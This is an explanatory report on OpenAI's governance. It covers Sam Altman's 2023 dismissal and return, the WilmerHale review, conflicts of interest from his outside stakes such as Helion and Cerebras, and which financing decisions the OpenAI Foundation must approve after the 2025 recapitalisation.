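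Over the weekend the directors discussed bringing Altman back. He texted Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree on an arrangement, but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work. On Sunday the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. They said Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Nadella then announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team.

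More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and join them. Murati signed first, and by early Monday Sutskever had signed too, four days after voting to dismiss Altman. Sutskever testified that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

On Tuesday night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor as chair, the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to stay. Altman testified that he had made the old board's departure a condition of his return.

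### Why the directors could not hold out

The directors had the same legal powers on Tuesday as on Friday. They could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could vote to overrule them, but they could not stop employees from leaving.

Many employees also had money at stake. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the tender offer had been due to finish as soon as December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell expected the sale to collapse or go ahead at a lower price, according to The Loadstar's excerpt from the same news site, The Information. HRKatha puts OpenAI's valuation at about $28 billion in April 2023. An employee with a stake worth $1 million in April could therefore have expected about $3 million if the tender offer went ahead. After Altman returned, OpenAI revived the sale at the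 original valuation and gave employees until 5 January 2024 to join it.

Microsoft's job offers made OpenAI employees' threat to quit much more believable. Employees who left might otherwise have given up their unvested shares as well as their jobs, but Microsoft was prepared to match both.

Microsoft could also have continued much of OpenAI's work without the nonprofit if it had hired the staff, since it already had the computers and broad rights to OpenAI's technology. The nonprofit's directors would still have controlled OpenAI, but the company would have had few researchers and would have relied on Microsoft for computing. Microsoft therefore had little need to threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing, and GeekWire's account of the unsealed messages does not include such a threat.

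Some investors also encouraged Altman. Vinod Khosla of Khosla Ventures said publicly that he wanted Altman back but would support "whatever he does next". With such offers, Altman could raise money elsewhere if the board refused to reinstate him.

Nadella had his own reasons to want a settlement. According to GeekWire, he testified that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI". He said hiring the staff was "definitely not my preferred thing" but better than losing them to a competitor, so Microsoft's plan protected it whether or not the board gave way.

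Not everyone signed the letter for money or out of loyalty to Altman. According to SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. So she was trying to protect OpenAI's mission, as the directors had been when they dismissed Altman.

### Microsoft's views on the new directors

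While negotiating his return on 21 November, Altman asked Microsoft's executives about possible directors. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reports on an unredacted version of their messages, introduced during Nadella's testimony in May 2026. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. He suggested Bing Gordon, a venture capitalist, but dropped the idea after Nadella pointed out Gordon's ties to Amazon. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their connections to Microsoft's competitors.

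Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who joined OpenAI's board the following March. Smith called Summers "too risky", but Altman said he would accept Summers and asked whether Microsoft could "live with it". Nadella asked to call Summers, who joined the board despite Smith's concern.

Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. The board was legally free to ignore them, and Summers's appointment is evidence that Microsoft had influence but not a veto. That influence was still a problem for the nonprofit, because its new directors would have to negotiate with Microsoft. Taylor, D'Angelo and Desmond-Hellmann were all on the board when it agreed to Microsoft's stake in the 2025 recapitalisation.

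A lawyer for Musk asked Nadella why none of the people he suggested had a background in AI safety. Nadella answered that he didn't think safety was the problem and that the board needed "the right sort of maturity". An investor could reasonably see it that way, but a charity whose mission depends on the safety of its technology might well look for different qualities.

### What the WilmerHale review found

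The new board had promised to investigate the dismissal. Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). The lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with members of the old board. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024.

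WilmerHale concluded that the old board dismissed Altman because it had lost trust in him, and that its public statement described its reasons accurately. It found that the directors had broad discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they acted quickly and did not warn important stakeholders, investigate fully or let Altman respond. They expected the dismissal to ease problems among the managers and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

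The summary also said that the decision did not arise from concerns about OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. That finding concerns the directors' reasons for acting, and doesn't establish that the statements were accurate or that the board had received enough information about fundraising.

The review's independence was limited. Taylor and Summers, who supervised the investigation into whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman, had joined the board under a settlement he helped negotiate. The board also published only a summary. This is common because companies usually want to keep legal advice confidential. Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, told Bloomberg Law that publicising the findings is generally not in a company's interest (*OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*). But OpenAI's nonprofit was a charity that owed its duties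 to a public mission, so it had more reason than an ordinary company to explain itself. Zilis testified that she was most worried by her impression that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

Toner and McCauley wished the new board well but stood by their decision. Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman* (2024) quotes their joint statement that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

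After the review, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors. OpenAI adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict of interest policy, and added board committees, including one on mission and strategy. It also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline could help keep the board better informed, because staff no longer had to go through the chief executive or approach a director themselves. The announcement did not mention a rule requiring executives to report on talks with investors or get permission for them.

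### Was the dismissal good oversight?

The argument for the directors is that they did what a nonprofit board is supposed to do. Schizer testified that a board should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from its chief executive, and may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. His opinion again rested on assumed facts, but several people who had worked closely with Altman described similar problems under oath. If the directors couldn't believe Altman's reports, they had little basis for judging the next financing deal.

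The directors' process was much harder to defend. The board had known since 2022 that it could miss a major launch, and it could have required written reports on products and fundraising before resorting to dismissal. It also failed to prepare the people whose support it needed. Murati's complaints had helped persuade the directors, yet she testified that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Nadella called their handling of the dismissal "amateur city" and said he never received a specific explanation. Experts interviewed for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was a more likely cause of the failure than bad legal advice.

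The directors may have had good reasons for secrecy. If Altman had already tried to remove Toner, as she alleged, warning him would have given him time to try again or to organise the staff. But this doesn't explain why the directors said so little after dismissing him. By Monday employees had read a short accusation with no examples, while their colleagues were telling them to support Altman.

Toner and McCauley later put more of the blame on the structure, writing in *The Economist* in 2024 that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", according to Hetzner. OpenAI is an imperfect test of this claim because they also made mistakes. The board might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had investigated fully and published its evidence. Waiting until the tender offer had closed would also have removed one of the employees' financial reasons to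 want Altman back.

Even with better preparation, the board would still have depended on Microsoft. The directors had the best chance of limiting that dependence before they approved the 2023 investment, when they could have asked for a term barring Microsoft from recruiting OpenAI's employees during a dispute.

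## What happens when an executive has a personal stake in a deal?

A company can still make the deal if the executive discloses the stake and leaves the decision to directors who have nothing to gain from it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has invested in several companies that sell to OpenAI or work with it. The board's chair has testified that Altman was open about these interests. But OpenAI has not published its detailed rules on conflicts, so outsiders have to rely mostly on testimony and press reports.

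### Why a stake in another company matters

Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, and his 2024 salary was about $66,000. He therefore gains little personally when OpenAI's valuation rises, but a deal with OpenAI can raise the value of his other assets.

Suppose the chief executive of an AI company owns 10% of a chip start-up worth $1 billion. The AI company places a large order with the start-up, which investors then value at $2 billion. The executive's stake rises from $100 million to $200 million. If the AI company overpaid by $50 million, an executive with no shares in the AI company would lose nothing. One who owned 1% of it would lose only $500,000, so a modest shareholding would barely change the incentive to make the deal.

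A personal interest can also be a spouse's investment, a future job or a seat on another company's board. A board seat creates a conflict even if the executive owns no shares in that company, because the executive owes duties to both companies.

### Five safeguards

Disclosure comes first because the other safeguards depend on it. Directors need to know how large the executive's stake is, how the deal would affect its value, and who suggested the deal. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law protects a deal from some legal challenges if disinterested directors approve it knowing the material facts. Since 2025, those facts have expressly included the executive's role in starting and negotiating the deal. An annual conflict-of-interest questionnaire isn't enough, because an executive could buy shares and begin negotiating before the next one is due.

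An executive with a personal stake in a deal should withdraw from the decision, which is known as recusal. A narrow recusal covers only the vote, while a stricter one also stops the executive from proposing the deal, negotiating it or supplying the forecasts that directors rely on. Even then, the staff who assess the deal may report to the executive and know which outcome the executive prefers.

The decision falls to disinterested directors, who have no stake in the deal and no close ties to the executive. If most of the board has an interest in the deal, section 144 requires a committee of at least two disinterested directors. These directors also need the power to negotiate, which Macmillan's special committee lacked.

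Those directors can compare the terms with the market by asking for competing bids, an independent valuation or the prices unrelated investors have paid. The comparison is easy for office space but much harder for electricity from a type of power plant that nobody has built yet.

Directors should also write down their reasons when they make a decision, and the alternatives they rejected. Minutes written before anyone knows how a deal will turn out are better evidence than a director's memory at a trial three years later.

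### The tax rule for charities

Federal tax law gives charities a strong incentive to follow these steps. Section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes insiders who receive more from a charity than they give in return. Insiders include directors, chief executives, their close relatives, and companies in which those people hold more than 35% of the votes.

If a charity pays a director $60 million for a building worth $40 million, the director has received an excess benefit of $20 million. The director owes a 25% tax on that benefit, or $5 million, and must also repay the $20 million with interest. A director who doesn't repay it in time owes a further tax of 200%, or $40 million. Managers who knowingly approved the deal can also owe tax, but no more than $20,000 per transaction.

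Under the regulations, the tax authority presumes that a price is fair if people without a conflict of interest approved it in advance, relied on data about comparable transactions, and promptly recorded their reasons. This rebuttable presumption can protect a charity's insiders, but the authority can still challenge the price if it has evidence that the data were unreliable.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 reports that the nonprofit had a written conflict policy, required annual disclosures and monitored compliance. It also reports that the process for setting the chief executive's pay included independent approval, comparable data and written records. It lists no excess benefits and no reportable business dealings with insiders. But these are the nonprofit's own answers, on a form that Altman signed. They also concern an organisation that spent only $7.8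 million that year, while OpenAI's subsidiaries make its large commercial deals.

Section 4958 can apply to a for-profit subsidiary if the charity controls it. For a corporation, the regulations define control as owning more than half of the stock by vote or value. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake is well below half by value, but its Class N stock elects every director, so the IRS could argue that the Foundation has more than half the votes. The regulations do not directly address this arrangement.

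It was also unclear before the 2025 recapitalisation whether the nonprofit controlled OpenAI's partnership. Control of a partnership means having a right to more than half of its profits or capital, not the power to manage it. The nonprofit managed the partnership but was due only a small share of its early profits.

Even where section 4958 applies, it taxes only overpayments. If OpenAI paid a fair price to a company that Altman partly owned, the deal could make his stake far more valuable without triggering the tax. The board would have to handle that conflict under its own policy and its directors' fiduciary duties.

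### When a negotiator must tell the board

The Delaware Supreme Court considered this question in *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (2020). John Haley was the chairman and chief executive of Towers Watson, a consulting firm, and led its merger negotiations with the insurance broker Willis. The two companies agreed on terms in June 2015, but many Towers stockholders thought the price was too low.

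That September, an investor who sat on Willis's board showed Haley a pay proposal for his future job running the combined company. The proposal could have increased his pay at least fivefold. According to the stockholders who later sued, Haley did not tell the Towers board about it, and he then renegotiated the merger terms with Willis.

A lower court dismissed the case, reasoning that the directors already knew Haley would run a larger company and probably earn more. The Delaware Supreme Court reinstated the claims. An executive must disclose a personal interest if it is material and a reasonable director would consider it significant in evaluating the deal. The directors might have supervised Haley more closely, or chosen another negotiator, if they had known about the proposal. The judges were deciding only whether the case could proceed, so they had to assume the stockholders' account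 was true.

*Disclosure Regarding Director's Conflict During Merger Negotiations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) advises directors who lead negotiations to err on the side of disclosure. The duty to disclose also continues after talks begin. Haley's alleged conflict arose after the companies signed their first agreement, so a disclosure at the start would not have covered it.

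### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Altman, rather than OpenAI, legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which began in 2021 and invested in young AI companies. He raised the money from outside investors and made the investment decisions, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The fund had $175 million from partners such as Microsoft, and OpenAI itself did not invest.

OpenAI told Axios in February 2024 that it had wanted to start quickly and that using Altman's name was "the easiest way to do that due to our structure", according to Critical Playground. OpenAI said it had always intended the arrangement to be temporary. A filing on 29 March showed that control of the fund had passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner there since 2021. According to Quartz, OpenAI said the arrangement involved "no personal investment or financial interest from Sam".

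In her unsworn 2024 interview, Helen Toner said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI startup fund. If she is right, the directors lacked important information, even though he may have had no money in the fund. The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund* puts its gross assets at more than $325 million by the time he transferred control. Someone who chooses which start-ups receive such sums can gain influence and favours without taking any profit. Press coverage of the fund mentions no recusal.

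Altman also raised money for ventures that did not carry OpenAI's name. Mathews (2023) reported in *Sam Altman quietly got $75M from the University of Michigan* that the university had backed his new venture capital fund earlier that year.

### Altman's investments in OpenAI's partners

A document filed in Elon Musk's lawsuit gave the fullest public account of Sam Altman's stakes in other companies. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) lists the holdings, some of which Altman acquired before he joined OpenAI. OpenAI's 2019 rule on disinterested votes would not have covered these holdings, because it dealt only with stakes in OpenAI's own partnership.

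The table adds deals from press reports. The amount of the Cerebras contract comes from Analytics Drift, a minor technology news site, and the Rain AI figures come from a December 2023 *Wired* report.

| Company | Altman's interest | Dealings with OpenAI | Reported recusal or board involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helion (fusion power) | $1.7 billion stake; chaired the board until March 2026 | Right to buy power; proposed investment of about $500 million, which OpenAI declined | Altman recused himself from the formal decision |
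| Cerebras (AI chips) | Stake of undisclosed size | $10 billion computing contract | None reported |
| Rain AI (AI chips) | More than $1 million invested | Non-binding 2019 plan to buy $51 million of chips | None reported |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million stake | Financial services | None reported |
| Retro Biosciences (ageing research) | $258 million stake | Research partnership | None reported |
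| Reddit (social media) | More than $600 million in 2024; sold by the end of 2025 | 2024 content partnership | Chief operating officer led the deal; independent directors approved it |
| Stoke Space (rockets) | Investment through his family office | Talks about buying the company or a controlling stake | None reported |
| Merge Labs (brain-computer interfaces) | Board seat but no shares | OpenAI investment announced in January 2026 | None reported |

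Altman may have stayed out of the decision even though no recusal was reported. According to Outlook Business, he testified that he stays out of discussions where he may have a conflict, and he called this routine corporate governance. However, the public evidence doesn't establish what the directors knew about his stakes in Cerebras and Rain AI when OpenAI agreed to the deals with those companies.

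OpenAI disclosed more about the Reddit deal. When it announced the partnership in May 2024, it said that Altman owned shares in Reddit, that its chief operating officer had led the work, and that its independent directors had approved the partnership. A statement like this gives outsiders at least a basic account of how the company handled a conflict.

### Helion and the limits of recusal

The best-documented case is Altman's stake in Helion. He has owned shares since 2014 and invested $375 million in 2021. Helion hopes to produce electricity by nuclear fusion, and OpenAI needs enormous amounts of it. According to GeekWire, Altman acknowledged at the trial that securing energy and computing took up "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI, including while he chaired Helion's board.

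The conflict had worried at least one director before 2024. According to Piedmont Exedra, Shivon Zilis testified that a proposal for OpenAI to buy a large amount of Helion's power made her concerned about Altman's candour. Helion had not shown that its technology worked at scale, and both Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had a financial interest in it. Brockman would therefore have been a poor choice to review the proposal in Altman's place.

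Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of later proposals. Helion was short of money and behind on its technical goals when Altman suggested that OpenAI put about $500 million into a $1 billion funding round. The round would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, over six times its previous valuation. If the court filing used the previous valuation to put Altman's stake at $1.7 billion, the stake would have risen to more than $10 billion on paper.

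Altman recused himself from the formal decision, and OpenAI declined to invest in Helion. This is the strongest evidence that OpenAI's safeguards can work, since staff and directors turned down a deal that would have made their chief executive several billion dollars richer. But Altman had proposed the investment. Employees who reviewed it doubted Helion's technology, and some avoided the internal channel for discussing the deal because they feared their messages might become evidence in court, so the directors may have received less candid advice than they needed.

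OpenAI made a separate agreement giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035. An option to buy can be a cheap way to secure energy that may never become available. The agreement also helps Helion, which has cited it in talks with investors. Coverage of the agreement does not describe how OpenAI's directors valued it or whether they considered how that benefit to Helion would affect Altman's stake in the company.

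Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a Chinese-language article openly hostile to Altman, reports that Thrive Capital invested in Helion in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion. It puts Altman's Helion stake at $4.1 billion or more after the deal. Thrive has also invested heavily in OpenAI. The article also says the value of his Cerebras stake rose more than sixfold in six months, helped by OpenAI's order. OpenAI's contracts were probably only one reason for these increases, since investors were paying high prices for AI chip and energy companies generally.

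The most important episode for fundraising came while SoftBank was finalising its $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Altman reportedly asked SoftBank to back Helion too, and it did. His position resembled Haley's, because he was negotiating for his company with an investor that could benefit him personally. SoftBank might have hoped for better terms from OpenAI in return, or Altman might have been reluctant to press SoftBank too hard.

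There is no public evidence that either happened, and SoftBank may simply have liked Helion's prospects. But a reasonable director would want to know about the request before approving SoftBank's terms, and might ask another executive to finish the negotiations. Business Today's summary doesn't mention whether Altman told the board. Recusing himself from OpenAI's decisions about Helion would not have dealt with this conflict, because it concerned OpenAI's own funding round.

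### Was the board well informed?

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, testified in May 2026 that Sam Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to Infinity Compliance's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*, a repost of a *Wall Street Journal* article. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) quotes Altman telling Musk's lawyers, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

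Taylor was testifying about the board he joined after Altman's dismissal in 2023. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some of the directors who dismissed Altman felt they knew too little about his start-up investments to judge how he might gain from OpenAI's deals. Both accounts may be accurate, since the new board tightened its policy. But Taylor's assurance and the earlier directors' complaint are both general, so neither establishes what Altman disclosed about a particular transaction.

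### The 2026 inquiries

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. Its listing plans had already drawn official attention, mostly from Republicans, to Altman's investments.

On 8 May the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Altman to provide, by 22 May, OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 and a briefing on the audit committee that reviews directors' and officers' conflicts. The House committee wanted to know whether money given to charities was being used to inflate the value of companies in which the charities' insiders had invested. Its chairman, James Comer, had supported Musk's work for the federal government, and Musk owns a competitor to OpenAI, so there is reason to be cautious about the committee's motives. But directors would need the same documents to assess the conflicts.

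Four days later, ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's filings closely. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) explains that they expected state pension funds to be "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares once stock indexes included the company. The letter is evidence of the states' concerns but does not establish that Altman broke the law.

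The attorneys general also complained that his lack of OpenAI shares gave him little reason to care about its financial performance. Giving him shares would help only if they were worth a lot compared with his outside investments. Owning shares would also give him a stronger personal reason to put OpenAI's profits ahead of the nonprofit's mission.

The investigation of OpenAI that 42 state attorneys general began in June is separate from these inquiries. Stan (2026), in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*, reports that it covered user safety, data practices and child protection. OpenAI's confidential listing documents reportedly showed that 45% of its first-quarter spending went to related parties. Much of that money paid for computing from investors such as Microsoft, so the figure doesn't measure Altman's conflicts.

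### What the audit committee does

The OpenAI board that took over after Altman's return assigned an audit committee to review conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, including him. Business Today reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had never published the details of the committee's role or of its stricter conflict policy.

Outsiders therefore don't know whether the audit committee must approve a deal or only review it, whether it sees a proposal before talks begin, or whether its members can hire their own advisers. They also don't know whether recusal stops an executive from proposing a deal, though the Helion proposal suggests the policy was either too narrow or not strictly followed.

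The California memorandum requires OpenAI to have robust conflict-of-interest policies and an audit and risk committee made up only of independent directors. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public confirmation in September 2026 that this committee existed in the required form, or of who sat on it. OpenAI may well have complied privately, but it could publish the policies and the committee's members without revealing commercial secrets. If it listed on a stock market, it would have to disclose significant transactions with insiders and describe how it reviews them.

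### Directors whose companies buy from OpenAI

Disinterested directors are the main protection against an executive's conflict of interest, but Not For Private Gain reported that six of the OpenAI Foundation's ten directors, including Altman, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market.

Taylor runs Sierra, which builds customer service chatbots using OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company, Quora, is a major OpenAI customer through its chatbot platform, Poe. David Vélez, who leads the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who leads the financial company BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. Their companies also buy from OpenAI. Adebayo Ogunlesi's firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres.

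The memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent, but the board itself decides whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence. If independence means only that a director does not work for OpenAI, eight of the nine directors qualify. If all the ties that Not For Private Gain identified were disqualifying, only three would qualify, and those three would have to fill every committee reserved for independent directors.

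Excluding directors whose companies are OpenAI customers from the count of independent directors is too strict for most decisions. A bank's chief executive may want lower prices and reliable service from OpenAI, but that gives them little reason to accept poor terms from an OpenAI investor. Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 even though Quora, the company D'Angelo runs, worked with OpenAI. Directors from customer companies can also bring useful knowledge of the products.

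The ties matter more when a decision affects the director's own company. Vélez and Vince should not vote on contracts with their employers, and Ogunlesi should disclose whether a proposed compute commitment would benefit his firm's fund. Recusal works less well for pricing because a general price change could affect four directors' companies at once. If Altman also recused himself from a deal because he had a stake in it, only a few directors might be left to decide it.

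## Which financing decisions need the OpenAI Foundation's approval today?

Very few financing decisions need the Foundation's approval. OpenAI Group needs it for a merger that changes control, a sale of important assets, or a change that would weaken the Foundation's own powers. But the Group can sell most kinds of new shares, borrow money and sign computing contracts without that approval. The Foundation influences those decisions mainly by choosing the Group's directors.

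The rules date from the October 2025 recapitalisation. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation sets out the rights of Class N stock, which only the Foundation holds. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded the main rights in the California memorandum, which OpenAI also signed. Delaware's attorney general obtained similar commitments in a separate statement.

### The six decisions on the list

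Paragraph 7 of the memorandum lists six things that OpenAI Group can't do without the Foundation's prior written approval while the Foundation holds Class N stock.

The Group needs the Foundation's approval to amend its corporate governance guidelines. Such guidelines usually cover matters such as board committees, conflicts of interest and what makes a director independent. If OpenAI's guidelines required executives to report talks with investors to the board, the Group would need the Foundation's approval to drop that rule. But the memorandum does not require the guidelines to include one.

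Any change to Article III of the certificate, which states the mission, also needs the Foundation's approval. If an investor offered $20 billion on the condition that the company replace its commitment to benefit all of humanity with a commitment to build useful products, the Foundation could refuse the change. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Article III also requires directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions, so removing that rule would need the Foundation's approval too.

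For large transactions, the Foundation's most important approval right covers a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets. In start-up financing, a deemed liquidation event is usually a merger or sale that gives new owners control of the company and pays preferred stockholders what they would receive if it were closing down. Assets are material if they matter to the Group and its subsidiaries as a whole, so selling the ChatGPT business would clearly count, but selling one office building would not. The memorandum gives no dollar figure, so OpenAI and the Foundation could disagree about a sale such as that of a chip design unit worth $15 billion.

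The Group needs this approval before it signs a definitive agreement, the full binding contract. The Foundation can therefore stop a merger before the Group has promised to complete it. But executives can negotiate the price and sign a term sheet first, and the list of decisions that need approval doesn't include a promise of 60 days' exclusivity.

Issuing new Class N stock also needs the Foundation's approval. Otherwise the Group's board could issue some to an investor, who would then share the Foundation's power to choose directors.

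For the same reason, the Group needs the Foundation's approval to create or issue other stock that carries a vote in the election of directors, or to add that vote to existing shares. An investor who wanted preferred stock with the right to elect one director would need the Foundation's agreement.

This rule has two exceptions, both for Class B common stock. The Group can authorise more Class B stock, and can issue it in an acquisition or similar transaction. For example, this rule would not require the Foundation's approval for OpenAI to buy a robotics company with $5 billion of Class B stock. The exception would not cover selling the same stock to an investor for cash.

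It is unclear why Class B stock needs an exception when the Foundation has the sole power to appoint directors. Class B may carry a vote on removing directors, or the lawyers may have added the exception as a precaution. If Class B has no vote on electing directors, the rule would not restrict selling it for cash.

The last item on the list covers changes to the certificate or bylaws that would "disproportionately and adversely affect" the Foundation's rights as holder of Class N stock. A bylaw that let Microsoft reject the Foundation's choice of directors would clearly need approval. An amendment that gave new investors the first claim on the proceeds of a sale probably would not, because it would reduce the value of employees' shares as well as the Foundation's ordinary shares and would leave the Class N rights intact.

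### The 21-day notice to the attorney general

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in the Group's certificate
- an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduces its other Class N rights
- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California.

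The notice has to include all the facts the attorney general needs to evaluate the proposal. If it arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday, it counts as filed on Monday, so the Foundation could consent no earlier than three weeks after that Monday. If it leaves out an important side agreement, it doesn't count as filed. The attorney general can ask for more information and hire experts at the Foundation's expense.

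In a merger, the Foundation must notify the attorney general before it approves the deal, and must approve the deal before the Group signs. The attorney general should therefore find out while the company can still withdraw. The memorandum does not give the attorney general a veto, but the notice leaves time to object or go to court.

The Foundation must approve more decisions than it must notify the attorney general about. If OpenAI sold a major business without changing control of the Group, the Foundation would have to approve the sale but would not have to notify the attorney general. Changes to the governance guidelines also require approval but not notice. The memorandum also lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. It does not list that decision as one that requires notice, though giving up the stock would presumably count as a change of control.

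Delaware has a similar arrangement. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance" among OpenAI's commitments. It says that Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain compared the two states' agreements clause by clause and found the same triggers in both, except that only California requires notice of a headquarters move. It knew of no event that had triggered either agreement.

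### What the list leaves out

An ordinary sale of shares that carry no vote on directors is the most important fundraising decision that does not require the Foundation's written consent. Delaware law still requires the Group's board to authorise the shares.

The certificate and Delaware's statement appear consistent with the memorandum. The memorandum quotes the certificate's wording for most of the list, and Not For Private Gain matches the same six approvals to Delaware's statement. OpenAI's recent fundraising also fits this reading. By September 2026 the Group had closed a $122 billion round, and Not For Private Gain reported that the certificate had not changed since the recapitalisation. However, the memorandum says that "definitive documents" describe the approval rights further, so a private agreement between the Foundation and the Group could add to them.

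The list sets no dollar amount above which the Foundation must approve a deal. It also doesn't mention loans, long-term purchase contracts, tender offers for employees' shares, or deals with companies in which executives have a stake. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI has promised that release to an investor, but the committee has no general power over financing.

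Another omission is the rights investors obtain by contract, such as the veto over mergers that Microsoft gained in 2019. OpenAI Group might not need the Foundation's approval to give a new investor the same veto today, because a contract need not change the certificate or the bylaws. OpenAI's charter still contains the promise to assist a safer developer, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that it is not in the certificate, where it would legally bind the Group.

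Venture capital investors often negotiate broader approval rights than the Foundation's. Their preferred stock may let them veto new shares that rank ahead of their own, or debt above a set amount. Those rights protect the value of their investment, while the Foundation's mostly protect the mission statement and its power to choose directors. The Foundation's shorter list helps OpenAI raise money quickly, but it gives the charity that is supposed to control the company fewer formal rights over financing than a start-up's lead investor might have.

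### Five financing cases

The table applies the list to five transactions. The amounts for the preferred stock and the loan are invented.

| Transaction | Foundation's written approval | 21-day notice |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion of preferred stock with no vote on directors | No | No |
| $10 billion bank loan | No | No |
| $250 billion computing contract | No | No |
| Merger that gives another company control | Yes, before signing | Yes |
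| Stock market listing | Probably, for some of the steps | Only if it changes control, the mission or Class N rights |

The preferred-stock round is the most common kind of deal. Donovan reports in *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* that the certificate allows about 17.9 billion shares of common stock and 5.5 billion of preferred stock, divided into several series. If a round needed more shares than that, OpenAI would have to amend the certificate, and stockholders would normally vote on the amendment. The Foundation could vote its ordinary shares like any other stockholder, but it would have a veto only if the amendment fell within one of the six items.

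An investor that wants a board seat can also ask the Foundation to appoint its candidate, so that OpenAI does not have to create stock with a vote on directors. The Foundation could refuse, or could appoint the candidate and later remove them.

A loan doesn't dilute existing stockholders, including the Foundation, but in a liquidation OpenAI would have to repay the lender before paying them anything. The lender might also limit further borrowing or take data centres as security. If OpenAI then failed to repay, the lender could try to sell the data centres. The Foundation must approve a sale of material assets, but the memorandum does not mention using those assets as security. The Foundation might therefore have no say until OpenAI was already in default.

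The computing contract is based on OpenAI's agreement to buy an additional $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, which the companies announced with the recapitalisation (Fortune, 2025). The commitment was half of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation at the time and nearly twice the value of the Foundation's stake. The Foundation's directors may have considered the contract when they approved the recapitalisation. But nothing on the list would require their approval if OpenAI Group signed a similar contract today, although the Group would need it to sell a business worth $250 billion.

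A merger that gives someone else control of OpenAI is the clearest example of a decision that needs the Foundation's approval. If OpenAI bought a smaller company for cash, it would not normally need approval, even if the price were very high.

It is less clear whether a stock market listing needs the Foundation's approval. On the day of the recapitalisation, Altman called a listing "the most likely path" because of OpenAI's need for capital, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). OpenAI has since filed for one but says it hasn't decided on the timing, Inside Philanthropy (2026) reports. Selling shares to the public doesn't need the Foundation's written approval if the shares carry no vote on directors. But companies usually rewrite their certificate, bylaws and governance guidelines before they list, and OpenAI would need approval for any change to the guidelines.

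Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. It also wants the Foundation to publish any written approvals it gives. These disclosures would also help investors, who would know before buying shares how much control the Foundation would keep.

### The power to appoint and remove directors

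The Foundation has power over who sits on the Group's board, so it can still influence a deal that is not on the list. Suppose the Group's board is about to approve a $20 billion round that commits OpenAI to releasing models faster than the Foundation thinks is safe. The Foundation could replace the directors before they vote, and the new directors could reject the deal.

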